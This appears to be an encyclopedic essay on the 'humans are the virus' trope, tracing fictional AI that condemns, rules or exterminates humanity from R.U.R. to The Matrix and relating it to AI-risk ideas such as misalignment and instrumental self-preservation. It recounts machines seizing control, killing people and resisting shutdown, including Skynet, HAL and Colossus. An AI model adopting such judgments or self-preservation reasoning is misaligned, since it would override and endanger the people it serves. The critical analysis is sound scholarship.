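# The "humans are the virus" trope in films and novels about AI

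## What the trope is and how to recognise it

In the "humans are the virus" trope, found in films and novels about artificial intelligence (AI), a machine concludes that humanity as a whole is ruining the planet or itself, and sets out to kill people, reduce their numbers or take control of them. Writers have used versions of this plot since the robot plays and pulp magazines of the early twentieth century, and it still appears in films and novels in 2026.

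The comparison with a virus comes from *The Matrix* (1999), a film in which machines keep most of humanity inside a simulation. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, interrogates Morpheus, the captain of a ship of free humans, to get the access codes to their city, Zion. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the film, Smith says he tried to classify the human species and concluded that humans are not mammals. Mammals reach a balance with their surroundings, he argues, whereas humans multiply until they have consumed everything and then spread somewhere else. The only other organism he knows of that lives this way is a virus. He calls humans "a plague" and says that he and his kind are "the cure."

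Twitter users also used the phrase in the spring of 2020, when they joked about the first COVID-19 lockdowns with the tagline "The Earth is healing. We are the virus." The historian of science Caitlin Kossmann, in an essay for the American Historical Association (2024), connected the jokes to the American environmentalism of the 1960s and 1970s. Books such as Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) had spread the fear that a growing population would soon reach the limits of what the planet could supply. The trope adds to this fear a machine that judges humanity from outside and has the power to act on its judgement.

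### The four parts

A story follows the trope when a machine condemns humanity as a whole and acts on that judgment. The trope has four parts: a charge against humanity, a standard to judge people by, a machine that acts as judge, and a punishment.

The charge is what humans have supposedly done. In the *ecological verdict*, they have damaged the Earth or other species. In other stories, the charge is war, self-destruction or a failure to improve. It applies to everybody, and the machines rarely distinguish the guilty from the rest. By contrast, Kossmann notes that some critics of the population argument blame the West's high-consumption lifestyle for a disproportionate share of environmental harm, and think the total number of people matters less.

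The standard is the rule that humans have failed to meet. Smith's standard is the balance that he thinks other mammals keep. The standard is easy to overlook because the charge alone can sound damning, but a storyteller needs it to reach a guilty verdict. Kossmann's account of James Lovelock, the chemist who first formulated Gaia theory, illustrates this. Gaia theory treats the living Earth as a self-regulating system. Lovelock sometimes worried that too many humans would make life harder for other species, and he called a chapter of a 1991 book "The People Plague". Yet in Kossmann's reading, he did not think people were morally wrong to pollute. Bacteria had filled the early atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive, and nobody thinks the bacteria were wicked. Lovelock could therefore accept much of Smith's description, including the metaphor, without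 finding humans guilty.

The judge is a machine, and its authority comes from seeming to know everything and want nothing. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the artificial mind Ultron comes to life, searches the world's databases for his purpose and immediately decides on global annihilation. According to an essay on the crime-fiction site CrimeReads that uses Ultron as an example, audiences accept this because people expect anything clever enough to see them as they are to find them inferior, but the low opinion of humanity is our own, since people write the stories. The machine often isn't neutral within the plot either. A few minutes after the virus speech, Smith admits to Morpheus that he hates the simulation, which he calls a zoo, and that he needs Zion destroyed so that he can leave.

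The machine then carries out a sentence, which may be to kill everyone, cull the population, or take control. In the *guardian version*, it takes control and rules people for their own good, without setting out to exterminate them. The best-known formula for this version comes from Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics begin by forbidding a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The later *Zeroth Law* extends this protection to humanity as a whole and ranks above the duty to individuals. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Laws of Robotics*, the Zeroth Law is implied in a 1950 story and stated outright in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). A robot under such a law can hurt some people, or overrule everyone, and still believe it is obeying.

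*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), a paper that sorts real and imagined AI failures into types, groups three guardian stories together: the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the film *I, Robot* (2004) and Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947). It describes the machines in all three as sharing the goal of imprisoning humanity to end conflict, which fits Williamson's story only loosely. His robots have orders to guard people from harm and follow them so thoroughly that nobody may do anything risky. "With Folded Hands" is at the edge of the trope because the robots take away people's freedom but hardly accuse anyone of anything.

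### Four well-known cases

| Judge | Charge | Intended beneficiary | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Smith, *The Matrix* (1999) | Humans use up every resource and spread, like a virus | Machines, and Smith himself | Control inside the simulation; death for the free humans of Zion |
| VIKI, *I, Robot* (2004) | Humans wage war, poison the Earth and risk destroying themselves | Humanity | Control, with some people killed along the way |
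| Klaatu and GORT, *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (2008) | Humans are killing the Earth and lack the will to change | The planet and its other species | Kill |
| Ultron, *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Humans had every chance to improve and did not | Unclear: the planet, world peace, or whoever comes after | Cull, close to extinction |

Only the 2008 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* both accuses humans of harming the planet and makes saving it the reason to kill them. Blogcritics' *DVD Review* quotes Klaatu's reasoning: "If the Earth dies, you die. If you die, the Earth survives." Moviefone's synopsis also says that humankind is to be exterminated so that the planet can live. But Klaatu, who passes this judgment, is an alien sent by a group of other civilisations. The machine is GORT, the giant robot that came with him, which breaks up into a swarm of tiny self-copying devices and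 begins the extermination. On a strict reading of the definition, the film should not count. It belongs with the others because it states the ecological verdict so plainly and because a machine carries it out.

Smith's charge is also ecological, but nothing he or the other machines plan would help the Earth. Earlier in the same interrogation, he compares humans to the dinosaurs and tells Morpheus, "The future is our world." He wants machines to replace humans, and the environmental argument is an addition to that aim.

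VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer, includes damage to the planet among several complaints about humans. Kotaku quotes her as saying that human countries wage wars, that people "toxify your Earth", and that they keep finding new ways to destroy themselves. She objects to all of this because it endangers humans. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *I, Robot* describes her plot as an attempt to take control of human affairs to protect humanity from itself, which places the film in the guardian version.

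Ultron is harder to classify, and descriptions of the film disagree about his aim. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the *Avengers* film says his mission is to save the planet. The studio's own synopsis on Disney+ says he pursues "world peace" through mass extinction. Shmoop's study guide *Ultron (James Spader)* focuses on his talk of evolution and meteors, and of a world "made clean for the new man to rebuild", and estimates that his plan would kill 99 per cent of the population. These are different aims, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. For example, who survives matters a great deal if Ultron wants a better humanity, but hardly at all if he wants a healthier planet. Shmoop doubts that the people most likely to survive a meteor strike would be an improvement.

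### Stories that look similar

Machines turn on people in many stories, but most of those machines pass no judgment on humanity as a species. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, a survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works, lists "uprising", the fear that AI will turn against us, as one of four basic fears about AI. The trope is a small part of that category, and four similar kinds of story are easy to mistake for it.

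In a slave-revolt story, the machines rebel over how humans have treated them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers revolt and kill most of humanity. The book chapter *Enslaved Minds* compares the play, the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels with the long history of human slave revolts, and argues that intelligent machines might be justified in breaking free, as human slaves were. The rebels may well come to hate all humans, in which case the story overlaps with the "humans are the virus" trope, but they would have reason to rebel even if humans had taken perfect care of the Earth.

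A machine can attack humans in self-defence without judging whether they deserve to live. It only has to believe that they are dangerous to it. In *Terminator 2* (1991), for example, the military computer Skynet attacks when its operators try to shut it down.

In a malfunction story, something has gone wrong inside the machine. According to a University of Edinburgh table of AI characters in film, conflicting instructions drive HAL 9000, the shipboard computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), insane, and he then attacks the crew. HAL also kills because the crew plan to disconnect him, so he belongs under self-defence as well, but he does not think badly of humankind.

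Some fictional machines barely think about people. The artificial intelligences in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) have their own concerns and treat humans as tools or bystanders.

One way to tell these stories apart is to ask what would make the machine stop. A machine rebelling against slavery might stop if it were freed, and Skynet might stop if it believed a promise to leave the power on. HAL would have to be repaired. A machine with no interest in people would need a different goal, and no plea or apology would stop it. A machine that has judged humankind could stop if it changed its mind, so screenwriters can have a human character argue in humanity's defence. Klaatu calls off the swarm after watching a woman and her stepson reconcile.

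### Terms from the debate on AI risk

Researchers who worry about real AI systems use a vocabulary that overlaps with these plots only in part.

*Misalignment* is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want it to pursue. CrimeReads retells an undramatic example from Amazon. The company trained a hiring program on several years of records to identify what separated successful applicants from the others, and the program began to weed out women, as the human recruiters had done. Amazon wanted to find good employees, but its program copied old decisions. VIKI is misaligned on a larger scale, since her makers wanted safe robots and she became a dictator. Unlike her, the Amazon program had no view of women or of anyone else.

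An *instrumental goal* is something worth seeking because it helps with almost any final goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the classic list of four: a goal-directed system will tend to make itself more efficient, protect its goal from alteration, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A system can't make further progress towards any objective once it stops running, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. The paper pairs this list with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent. On that view, a very intelligent machine could have a trivial purpose, and its intelligence would not by itself make it a wise judge of anybody.

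Researchers disagree about how much danger follows from this. The stock example is a superintelligent machine that exists to make paperclips. In the version described in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the machine comes to treat people as obstacles because their goals do not perfectly match its own. The paper objects that such scenarios picture an intelligent agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal, and that an obsession with paperclips would confine a machine to a very small niche. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the modest claim that certain sub-goals are useful for many purposes from the much stronger claim that AI systems will pursue them to the point of catastrophe, and argues that the leading arguments do not establish the stronger claim.

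*Indifference*, in this debate, is the idea that a powerful AI could harm people as a side effect of its goal, without feeling or judgment about them. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) states that extinction, if it came, would result "neither from vengeance nor from war" but from optimisation that treats humanity as a negligible variable. The paperclip machine is indifferent in this sense. What it does to humanity resembles a sentence, but it makes no charge and applies no standard, so it falls outside the trope.

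*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human feelings and motives to something that may not have them. Smith, a computer program disgusted by the smell of people, is an extreme case. This is not a fault in a screenplay, since an audience can follow disgust much more easily than it can follow an optimisation process. It becomes a problem when people mistake the fictional motive for the real hypothesis. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) complains that most essayists on the risks of superintelligence explicitly reject the robot uprising, yet critics keep attacking the plots of films as if those essayists had proposed them.

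### Two questions

Each fictional machine argues from premises to a conclusion, so one can check whether its charge against humans is true, whether it judges them by a fair standard, and whether killing or ruling people would follow even if both were granted. For example, Smith's claim that other mammals live in balance with their environment may be false, and VIKI may have no right to govern even if its claims about war are true.

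The trope may also affect what people believe about AI, though it is hard to establish whether a film changes anyone's beliefs. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines* argues that popular perceptions of AI, which may be quite detached from the technology, can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it. Films remain a common reference point. *AI might be watching you* (Coyle and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press guide to AI on screen published this July, names *Age of Ultron* first. Language models also learn from these stories. Developers start building them with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, including fiction about machines that decide humanity must be eliminated.

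## Machines that judged humans before The Matrix, 1920 to 1998

For about fifty years after *R.U.R.*, the best-known machines that turned on humanity were not concerned about the environment. Some complained that people were idle or warlike, some treated people as a danger to themselves, and one hated people for having built it. The accusation that humans were harming the planet entered these stories in the 1970s, and at first a human character made it.

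### Idleness

In *R.U.R.*, an island factory sells artificial people called robots all over the world, first as workers and later as soldiers. In the Czech text on Project Gutenberg, a newspaper reports that robot troops have murdered more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders. Then no mail reaches the island for a week. When a boat comes, it brings only bales of a leaflet addressed to the robots of the world.

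In Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's 1923 English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Harry Domin, who runs the factory, reads aloud a leaflet in which the robots declare "man our enemy, and an outlaw in the universe." They claim to be stronger, more intelligent and more highly developed than man, whom they call their parasite. The leaflet orders robots to kill every man and woman, preserve the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, destroy everything else, and go back to work.

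In the Czech text of Čapek's *R.U.R.*, man is a *psanec*, an outlaw. David Wyllie's translation changes this to "the blight of the universe", which makes it look as if a robot had anticipated Agent Smith by almost eighty years. Selver's translation stays close to the Czech on this line, although he merged two robot characters and toned down the ending, according to an online introduction to the play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Čapek does use the word "parasite" (*parazit*), a biological insult, but the complaint behind it is economic, because the humans live off the robots' labour.

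Radius, a robot with an unusually large brain, has already made the same complaint to Domin's wife, Helena. He tells her that people are less capable than robots and merely give orders. When she suggests putting him in charge of other robots, he says he wants to be the master of people.

Some of the human characters partly agree with the charge. Alquist, the head of construction, who lays bricks to calm his nerves, says people no longer reach out for their food. Women have stopped having children, and Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, suspects this is because the world no longer needs human beings. Humanity is already dying out when the robots exterminate it. They spare Alquist because he works with his hands, as they do.

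The robots condemn humans for failing to work, not for harming nature. They would keep a mine but destroy a forest as part of "everything else". The charge is a weak argument for killing people. Humans in the play are idle because they built robots to do their work, and their idleness alone doesn't harm the robots. The robots might have a real grievance about their own labour, but they ask to get back to work, not to rest. Gall also confesses that, at Helena's request, he secretly changed the way he made some of the robots, which left them more irritable and more like people. The robots may therefore have hated humans before they came up with reasons for it.

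### Danger to themselves

The idleness that humans are accused of in *R.U.R.* becomes their punishment in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947). Underhill, a struggling salesman of clumsy household androids, finds that a rival has opened in his town. The rival's machines, small black humanoids with blind steel eyes, follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", which is close to the first of Asimov's laws. They take over his business, saying that nobody needs to look after himself any more. When he drives through a red light, a humanoid pulls him over and tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that its function is not to punish anyone.

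The accusation against humanity comes from Sledge, Underhill's lodger, who designed the humanoids. In the later part of the story, reprinted in Silverberg's anthology *Men and Machines*, he explains how he came to build them. The woman he hoped to marry died in a wartime laboratory accident, when a new virus escaped. Then his discovery in physics became a weapon, and a second war wrecked his planet in less than a year. Having lost his faith in people, he set out to make machines "able to save men from themselves". He secured their central brain against human interference, and their design still reflected his low opinion of people after he had changed his mind.

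As a result, the humanoids forbid many activities, including most active sports. They also forbid science because laboratories can produce dangerous things. Scholars have nothing to do, since the machines can answer any question. People who remain unhappy receive drugs, hypnosis or brain surgery. A man who breaks into Sledge's office to kill him comes back from the operating room with a silly grin and says he likes the humanoids.

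Williamson takes the guardian's case seriously. Two wars had killed most of the people on Sledge's planet, and the humanoids end war, crime and poverty. If staying alive and uninjured were all that mattered, it would be hard to fault them. Sledge answers that people also need something to do and the freedom to choose it, and that the Prime Directive left this out. The directive also calls for obedience, but the humanoids ignore any order that might lead to harm. They are misaligned but not malicious, which makes them closer to what researchers worry about than the machines in most later films.

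### War, and having built the machine

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (in the American science-fiction magazine *If*, 1967) begin in almost the same way. A superpower puts a computer in charge of its weapons, the computer contacts and joins with its counterpart on the other side, and humans lose control. Jones's machine then abolishes war, while Ellison's fights the war to its end.

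In the 1970 film of Jones's book, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the machine explains its reasoning in a broadcast to the world, quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." Colossus adds that it will not permit war, which it calls wasteful and pointless, and that man is his own worst enemy. Strange Horizons, an online magazine of speculative fiction, explains that since humans are the greatest source of war, a machine that has to guarantee peace must control them. The robots that police the planets in the 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* also enforce peace, but other civilisations had chosen to live under them, whereas nobody chose Colossus as a ruler.

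Colossus controls people with the weapons they gave it. It fires a missile when the two governments cut its link to the Soviet machine, and later detonates warheads in their silos to punish sabotage. *Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970)*, an online essay about the film, points out that the plot depends on the superpowers having irrevocably given up control of their missiles. Colossus also promises to solve famine, disease and overpopulation, and expects people to come to love it. Environmentalists worried about overpopulation too, but Colossus means to solve it for humanity's benefit.

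Colossus's argument against humans is better than most, because humans do start wars and a nuclear war could kill nearly everyone. Its weak point is what Colossus means by "peace". Colossus keeps the peace by threatening cities with nuclear weapons, as the superpowers already did, and by killing thousands of people to prove that its threats are real. It has replaced two nuclear powers with one that nobody can vote out or overthrow. Its makers asked it to prevent war but didn't ask it to protect anything else they wanted to keep, including their own right to decide.

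Ellison's computer, AM, grew out of three computer complexes that the Americans, Russians and Chinese built during a third world war. Once conscious, it killed everyone but five people, whom it keeps alive indefinitely to torture. In a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, AM says that engraving the word "hate" all over its 387.44 million miles of circuits would not come close to expressing the hate it feels for humans.

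AM hates humans because they made it. John B. Ower's *Manacle-Forged Minds*, a 1974 essay on computers in science fiction, cites the passage in which the narrator explains this. Humans had accidentally given AM a mind and left it trapped in a machine with nothing to do with that mind: "He could not wander, he could not wonder, he could not belong." Ower reads AM's loathing as disguised envy of its prisoners' bodies and, above all, their ability to die. Two of the five prisoners kill the other three, and then one of those two kills the other. AM is furious and turns the survivor into a blob of jelly that can neither die nor scream.

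AM lacks one of the trope's four parts, a standard. People could have satisfied it only by never building it, and most of its victims had no part in that. A creature brought into a miserable existence may have a claim against whoever is responsible, but that claim could not justify killing several billion strangers, and torturing the last five survivors does not relieve AM's misery. Colossus has a standard but hardly any feelings. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes it as "emotionless, arrogant". Colossus's rule would be easier to live under than AM's and perhaps harder to argue against, since some of its subjects might accept it for the sake of peace. Later machine judges often reason like Colossus and despise people as AM does.

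*The Terminator* (1984) returned to the defence computer but gave it almost no argument against humanity. Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from 2029, explains that the military had trusted a computer network, Skynet, to run everything. Skynet became intelligent, came to see all people as a threat, not only the enemy, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The audience never hears Skynet's own account. Its only reason is that humans are dangerous, and in the 1991 sequel people try to shut it down, which gives it some grounds for thinking so. Skynet acts in self-defence, but it targets every human being, as it would if it had judged the whole species.

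### Damage to the Earth

In *Silent Running* (1972), the last forests grow under domes attached to spaceships near Saturn. Freeman Lowell, who tends them, hopes they will one day return to Earth. Instead, the crews receive orders to blow up the domes and put the ships back into commercial service. Lowell kills one of his three crewmates in a fight over a dome and traps the other two in another dome he has set to explode.

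Before the killings, Lowell complains to his crewmates that life on Earth is the same everywhere and that children there will never see a growing leaf. One of them replies that Earth has hardly any disease, no poverty, and work for everybody. Lowell thinks the forests are worth keeping for their own sake, and the film doesn't claim that humanity will die without them. Most viewers will probably agree with him until he starts killing to save the forests. He has doubts too, and the men's deaths haunt him. The film has a man, rather than a machine, judge and kill people. In the end Lowell blows up the ship with himself on board, leaving a small robot with a watering can to care for the last forest.

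In Brian Aldiss's "Neanderthal Planet" (1969), machines rule people but don't accuse them of harming anything. The artificial minds that run a future Manhattan keep the 19,940 surviving humans on a reserve and mostly ignore them, finding them backward and dull. The humans are in the position of wild animals, which survive on whatever land a more powerful species leaves them. When a writer called Anderson escapes, the machines recapture him and question him about one of his stories, in which settlers on a harsh planet slide back into a Neanderthal way of life. Anderson suggests that the story may be about a society that cannot advance while something primitive holds it back. The machines apparently apply this to themselves, because they leave within a week.

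The first well-known machine to accuse humans of harming the environment may be Proteus IV, the computer in the film *Demon Seed* (1977), though lesser-known stories could well contain an earlier one. Its makers ask it to work out how to mine metals from the ocean floor. Proteus refuses because the mining would kill enormous numbers of sea creatures to satisfy human demand for metal. Its objection is a good one, and declining to help is a proportionate response. The rest of its conduct is monstrous. It imprisons its designer's wife in her own computer-controlled house and forces her to bear its child. It does this because it wants a body, and it never proposes to punish humanity for harming the sea.

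*Mobile Fighter G Gundam*, a Japanese animated series that began in 1994, combined the environmental charge against humans with a decision to exterminate them. To restore the Earth's ruined environment, a scientist builds a giant machine that can repair and copy itself. After a crash damages the machine, its program settles on getting rid of humans as the way to do the job. It makes the same kind of mistake as Colossus, because its makers gave it one goal without specifying that people should be there to enjoy the result. The series treats the machine's conclusion as a fault caused by the crash, so the writers don't have to answer it.

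By 1998, a screenwriter could borrow a machine that judges humanity from a long line of stories, and could take from Williamson and Jones its excuse that it is guarding people. None of these machines calls humans a disease, but that image was common in writing about population and the environment. In *Science* in 1955, the physician Alan Gregg of the Rockefeller Foundation compared human population growth to a cancer. Ehrlich used the same comparison in *The Population Bomb*, and Lovelock's "People Plague" belongs to the same tradition. The biologist David Graber went further in a 1989 *Los Angeles Times* review of Bill McKibben's *The End of Nature*, calling humans a plague on themselves and on the Earth. He wrote that until they chose to rejoin nature, some people could only hope for the right virus to come along.

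## Agent Smith's speech in The Matrix, 1999

Ten years after Graber's review, the Wachowskis, who wrote and directed *The Matrix*, had a machine make the comparison between humans and disease. Agent Smith's virus speech is eleven sentences long and comes in the middle of an interrogation. He makes two other speeches during the interrogation, and they make him seem much less impartial.

### The interrogation

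Smith catches Morpheus because Cypher, one of Morpheus's crew, has agreed to betray him in return for a rich and ignorant life inside the simulation. When the agents ambush the crew, Morpheus attacks Smith so that Neo, the hacker he believes will free humanity, can get away. Smith defeats Morpheus, and the agents hold him in an office and drug him. Tank, the ship's operator, explains that the agents are breaking into Morpheus's mind and that he will eventually tell them anything.

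Smith begins by admiring the city outside the window, where people don't know they live in a simulation. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, he tells Morpheus that the machines first built humans a perfect world, but nobody would accept it and "entire crops were lost." Some of the machines thought they lacked the programming language to describe such a world. Smith thinks instead that humans "define their reality through misery and suffering." He doesn't say why he blames humans rather than the programmers.

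The philosopher Slavoj Žižek, in an essay on No Subject's *The Matrix* page, calls Smith's account "much more Freudian" than that of Morpheus, who thinks people feel something is wrong because their world is fake. In *Stalling Zion*, Cunningham (2003) points out that the machines then rebuilt the simulation with the class and racial inequalities of the late twentieth century. He argues that this helps the machines because divided people are less likely to rebel together. No machine in the film admits to such a plan, and Cunningham concedes that the film shows no open racial conflict. But the machines designed the second simulation, so they are responsible for at least some of the misery in it.

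The virus speech follows an interruption in which the agents realise that Cypher's plot may have failed and Smith orders an attack on Morpheus's ship. Smith then offers Morpheus "a revelation" that humans behave like a virus.

Afterwards Smith asks why the drug isn't working. Another agent suggests they are asking the wrong questions, and Smith orders his colleagues out and removes the earpiece that connects him to them. WhatCulture's *10 Amazing Character Moments In The Matrix Trilogy* identifies this scene as the point where the audience learns that he is an anomaly among the agents. Smith tells Morpheus that he hates "this zoo" and can't stand the smell, "if there is such a thing", and that he fears it has infected him. He says he must get out, and threatens to kill Morpheus unless he hands over the codes.

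While Smith's earpiece is out, Neo and Trinity, another member of the crew, shoot their way into the building. The other agents return, ask Smith what he was doing and realise he doesn't know about the attack. The agents had expected the crew to kill Morpheus to protect Zion, and Tank was about to do so when Neo stopped him. Smith, who has just explained the human species to Morpheus, did not foresee that Morpheus's friends would come for him.

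### The argument step by step

Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every other mammal instinctively reaches a balance with its environment.
2. Humans multiply until they have used up every natural resource, and then survive by moving somewhere else.
3. Humans are therefore not really mammals.
4. The one other organism that lives like this is a virus.
5. Humans are therefore a disease of the planet.
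6. The machines are the cure.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are claims about nature that a biologist could check. Step 3 adds nothing to the argument, because a species that ruins its surroundings does the same damage whether or not it is a mammal. But it does make humans sound less like animals an audience might want to protect.

The argument would fail at step 5 even if the biology were right. Saying that two organisms spread in the same way only describes them, while calling one a disease implies that it harms a patient whose health matters. Smith moves from the description to the accusation by switching from "virus" to "disease", "cancer" and "plague". The switch is easy to miss because most people think about viruses mainly when they are ill. To justify it, he would need to argue that the planet can be healthy or sick, and that its health matters more than human lives. Many people who would accept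 the first claim would reject the second.

In step 6, Smith moves from accusing humans to sentencing them. He doesn't consider milder remedies, such as smaller families or lower consumption, and he gives no reason to think machines would treat the Earth any better. The machines are a cure only if they make the Earth better off, so his claim depends on what they have done to it.

### What the machines have done

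Smith's description of humans is about two hundred years out of date. Morpheus tells Neo that the year is closer to 2199 than to 1999, and that most people now lie in fields of pods, where machines grow them for their body heat and electricity. Together with "a form of fusion", this gives the machines all the energy they need. The machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. Mann and Hochenedel's *Evil Demons, Saviors, and Simulacra in The Matrix* describes these humans as "a renewable resource". They can't multiply or move to a new area, as Smith says humans do, because the machines decide how many of them there will be. The machines are breeding the species Smith calls a plague, which undercuts his claim that they are the cure.

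The free humans aren't spreading either. Their last city is deep underground, near the warmth of the Earth's core. The surface, which Morpheus calls "the desert of the real", has ruined cities under a black sky and hardly any living nature left for the machines' "cure" to save.

Humans did much of this damage. Morpheus admits that "it was us that scorched the sky", in an attempt to cut the machines off from solar power. This is a far more serious charge than overusing resources, yet Smith never mentions it. His revelation came during his time in the simulation, where the environment is software that machines wrote. In his first speech, he says that human civilisation became the machines' own once the machines started thinking for people, which would make the wasteful society he has been watching partly theirs.

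*The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of nine animated shorts that the Wachowskis produced, gives the machines a better grievance. In its two-part story "The Second Renaissance", humans build robot servants and grow idle and conceited, much like the humans in *R.U.R.* In 2090 a household robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who had threatened it, and tells a court that it did not want to die. The court rules against it, and governments set out to destroy all robots. The survivors found a country, Zero One, whose industry soon outcompetes every other country's. They ask to join the United Nations, which refuses and blockades them. In 2148 it attacks them with nuclear weapons. The machines declare war, and when the humans are losing, they darken the sky.

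In the 1999 film, Morpheus says nobody knows who struck first. According to *The Animatrix*, a robot was the first to kill, but humans started the purge and dropped the first bombs. The machines complain about slavery and survival, not the environment, and they damage the Earth too. After the humans surrender, the machines' representative signs the agreement and then sets off a nuclear bomb that destroys New York. The machines had good reason to defend themselves, but that does not justify farming their enemies' descendants.

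Smith could have defended the machines as guardians, arguing that the simulation keeps billions of people alive, and fairly comfortable, on a planet that could no longer support them. Mann and Hochenedel point out that Morpheus wants to end life as those people know it and wake them up in a wasteland, and they regard Cypher's wish to return to the simulation as rational. The guardian argument would be harder to answer than the virus speech, although the machines run the simulation for power and never ask anyone's permission. Perhaps Smith doesn't make it because it would require him to care whether people are comfortable.

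### Whether Smith speaks for the machines

In the virus speech, Smith says "we are the cure." Once the other agents have gone, he says "I", and talks about what he hates and how he will get free. The change suggests that he speaks first for the machines and then for himself, but the machines' behaviour in the sequels casts doubt on whether they want to cure the world of humans. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Neo learns that the machines allowed Zion to exist because some people will always reject the simulation. They periodically destroy the city and let a chosen group rebuild it, so they have no plan to rid the world of people, or even of free people. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), they make peace with Zion.

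The other agents show no sign of Smith's revulsion either. In *The Diverse Super Powers of Keanu Reeves* (Chicago Review of Books, 2019), an extract from his book *Mixed-Race Superman*, Will Harris compares them to anti-virus software and says that Smith takes the fight personally. *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, a web page containing only this scene, describes Smith as dropping the agents' computer-like manner to reveal "a philosopher and a frustrated man."

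Hugo Weaving, who plays Smith, helped make him sound impartial. He chose an accent from nowhere in particular and the authoritative, neutral delivery of a newsreader, according to GameSpot's *The Matrix*, a list of facts about the film. Laurence Fishburne, who plays Morpheus, compared Smith to the American news anchor Walter Cronkite. In Dark Horizons' *Hugo Weaving for "The Matrix Reloaded"*, Weaving recalled that he was reluctant to audition until he read a scene with Smith and found the character "very funny".

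Smith's disgust removes a reason to trust him, though it doesn't make his argument false. He presents his conclusion as something he noticed while classifying species, like a naturalist with no stake in the result, but he loathes humans and wants to leave the place where he has to deal with them. He also needs a prisoner to talk, which gives him a motive to say whatever might break the man's spirit. A zoologist would normally start with features such as hair and milk, and Smith's revulsion may explain why he classifies humans by the harm they do instead.

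Smith's plan to get free may not have worked. He says that once Zion has fallen there will be "no need for me to be here", but according to SparkNotes, the system deletes programs that have fulfilled their purpose. In WhatCulture's interpretation, he recognises that success would make him obsolete. But he talks as if it would release him, so he may not have thought it through.

Several critics see Smith as a familiar kind of human official. Harris hears the language of racism in the complaint about smell, which a white man in a suit makes to a black prisoner. Harris quotes a settler at the Cape of Good Hope in 1652 who wrote that the local Khoikhoi people "all smell fiercely." Cunningham connects Morpheus's capture, in which riot police beat him with clubs, to earlier images of the oppression of African Americans. But not everyone reads the films this way. *Racing the Matrix* (2006), a study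 of how people discussed race in the trilogy, found white nationalist interpretations as well as multicultural ones.

The critic Manuel Betancourt, writing in the *Los Angeles Times*, describes Smith as "a corporate weapon to be wielded against workers," according to an April 2024 post on Emory ScholarBlogs. The post adds that Smith trusts the system "deeply and blindly", but this fits the other agents better than Smith, who takes out his earpiece to say how much he hates it. The racial and corporate readings both explain Smith's manner more convincingly than his argument, because a colonial official or a company enforcer would not normally condemn the whole human race.

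### Smith becomes a virus

At the end of the first film, Neo jumps into Smith's body and appears to destroy him. Smith survives, and in *Reloaded* he no longer works for the machines. Before, he could take over only one person in the simulation at a time, but now he turns people and programs into copies of himself by pushing his hand into them, and the earlier copies remain. He also overwrites the mind of Bane, a crew member from Zion, and uses Bane's body to enter the real world.

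By *Revolutions*, nearly everyone in the simulation is Smith. The Oracle, a program that helps the free humans, warns Neo that Smith will destroy both worlds unless somebody stops him. Smith fits his own description of humanity far better than the people in the pods do. He has multiplied until he has used up every available body and begun to spread to another area, and like a real virus he needs hosts to copy himself. The machines can't stop him, even though he is one of their own programs, so they rely on a human, Neo, who offers to do it in return for peace. Neo lets Smith overwrite him, which gives the machines a way to delete every copy.

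Smith may be right about people even though he also behaves like a virus. But his behavior ruins the contrast he drew between humans, who consume without limit, and machines, which stop them. In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), he can no longer copy himself and has lost interest in curing the planet, but he still wants to be free. He briefly helps Neo while fighting to keep the freedom he has come to enjoy.

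### The speech without Smith

People have quoted the virus speech in arguments that have little to do with the film. Jordan Ballor used it in *The Matrix anthropology*, a post on the Acton Institute's blog, to criticise the view of humanity behind an exhibit called "The Human Zoo". He also quoted Smith's remarks about the zoo and the smell, and pointed out that the speaker was software representing machines that treat humans "as essentially batteries".

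*Was Agent Smith Right?*, a Substack essay by jackrabbitrocks from 2025 or later, opens with the virus speech but leaves out the remarks about the zoo and the smell. The writer says that nobody in the film refutes the speech, and argues that Smith was partly right, because humans resemble an invasive species more than a virus, but wrong to think them the only species that behaves this way. One reader commented that "the bad guys were telling the truth."

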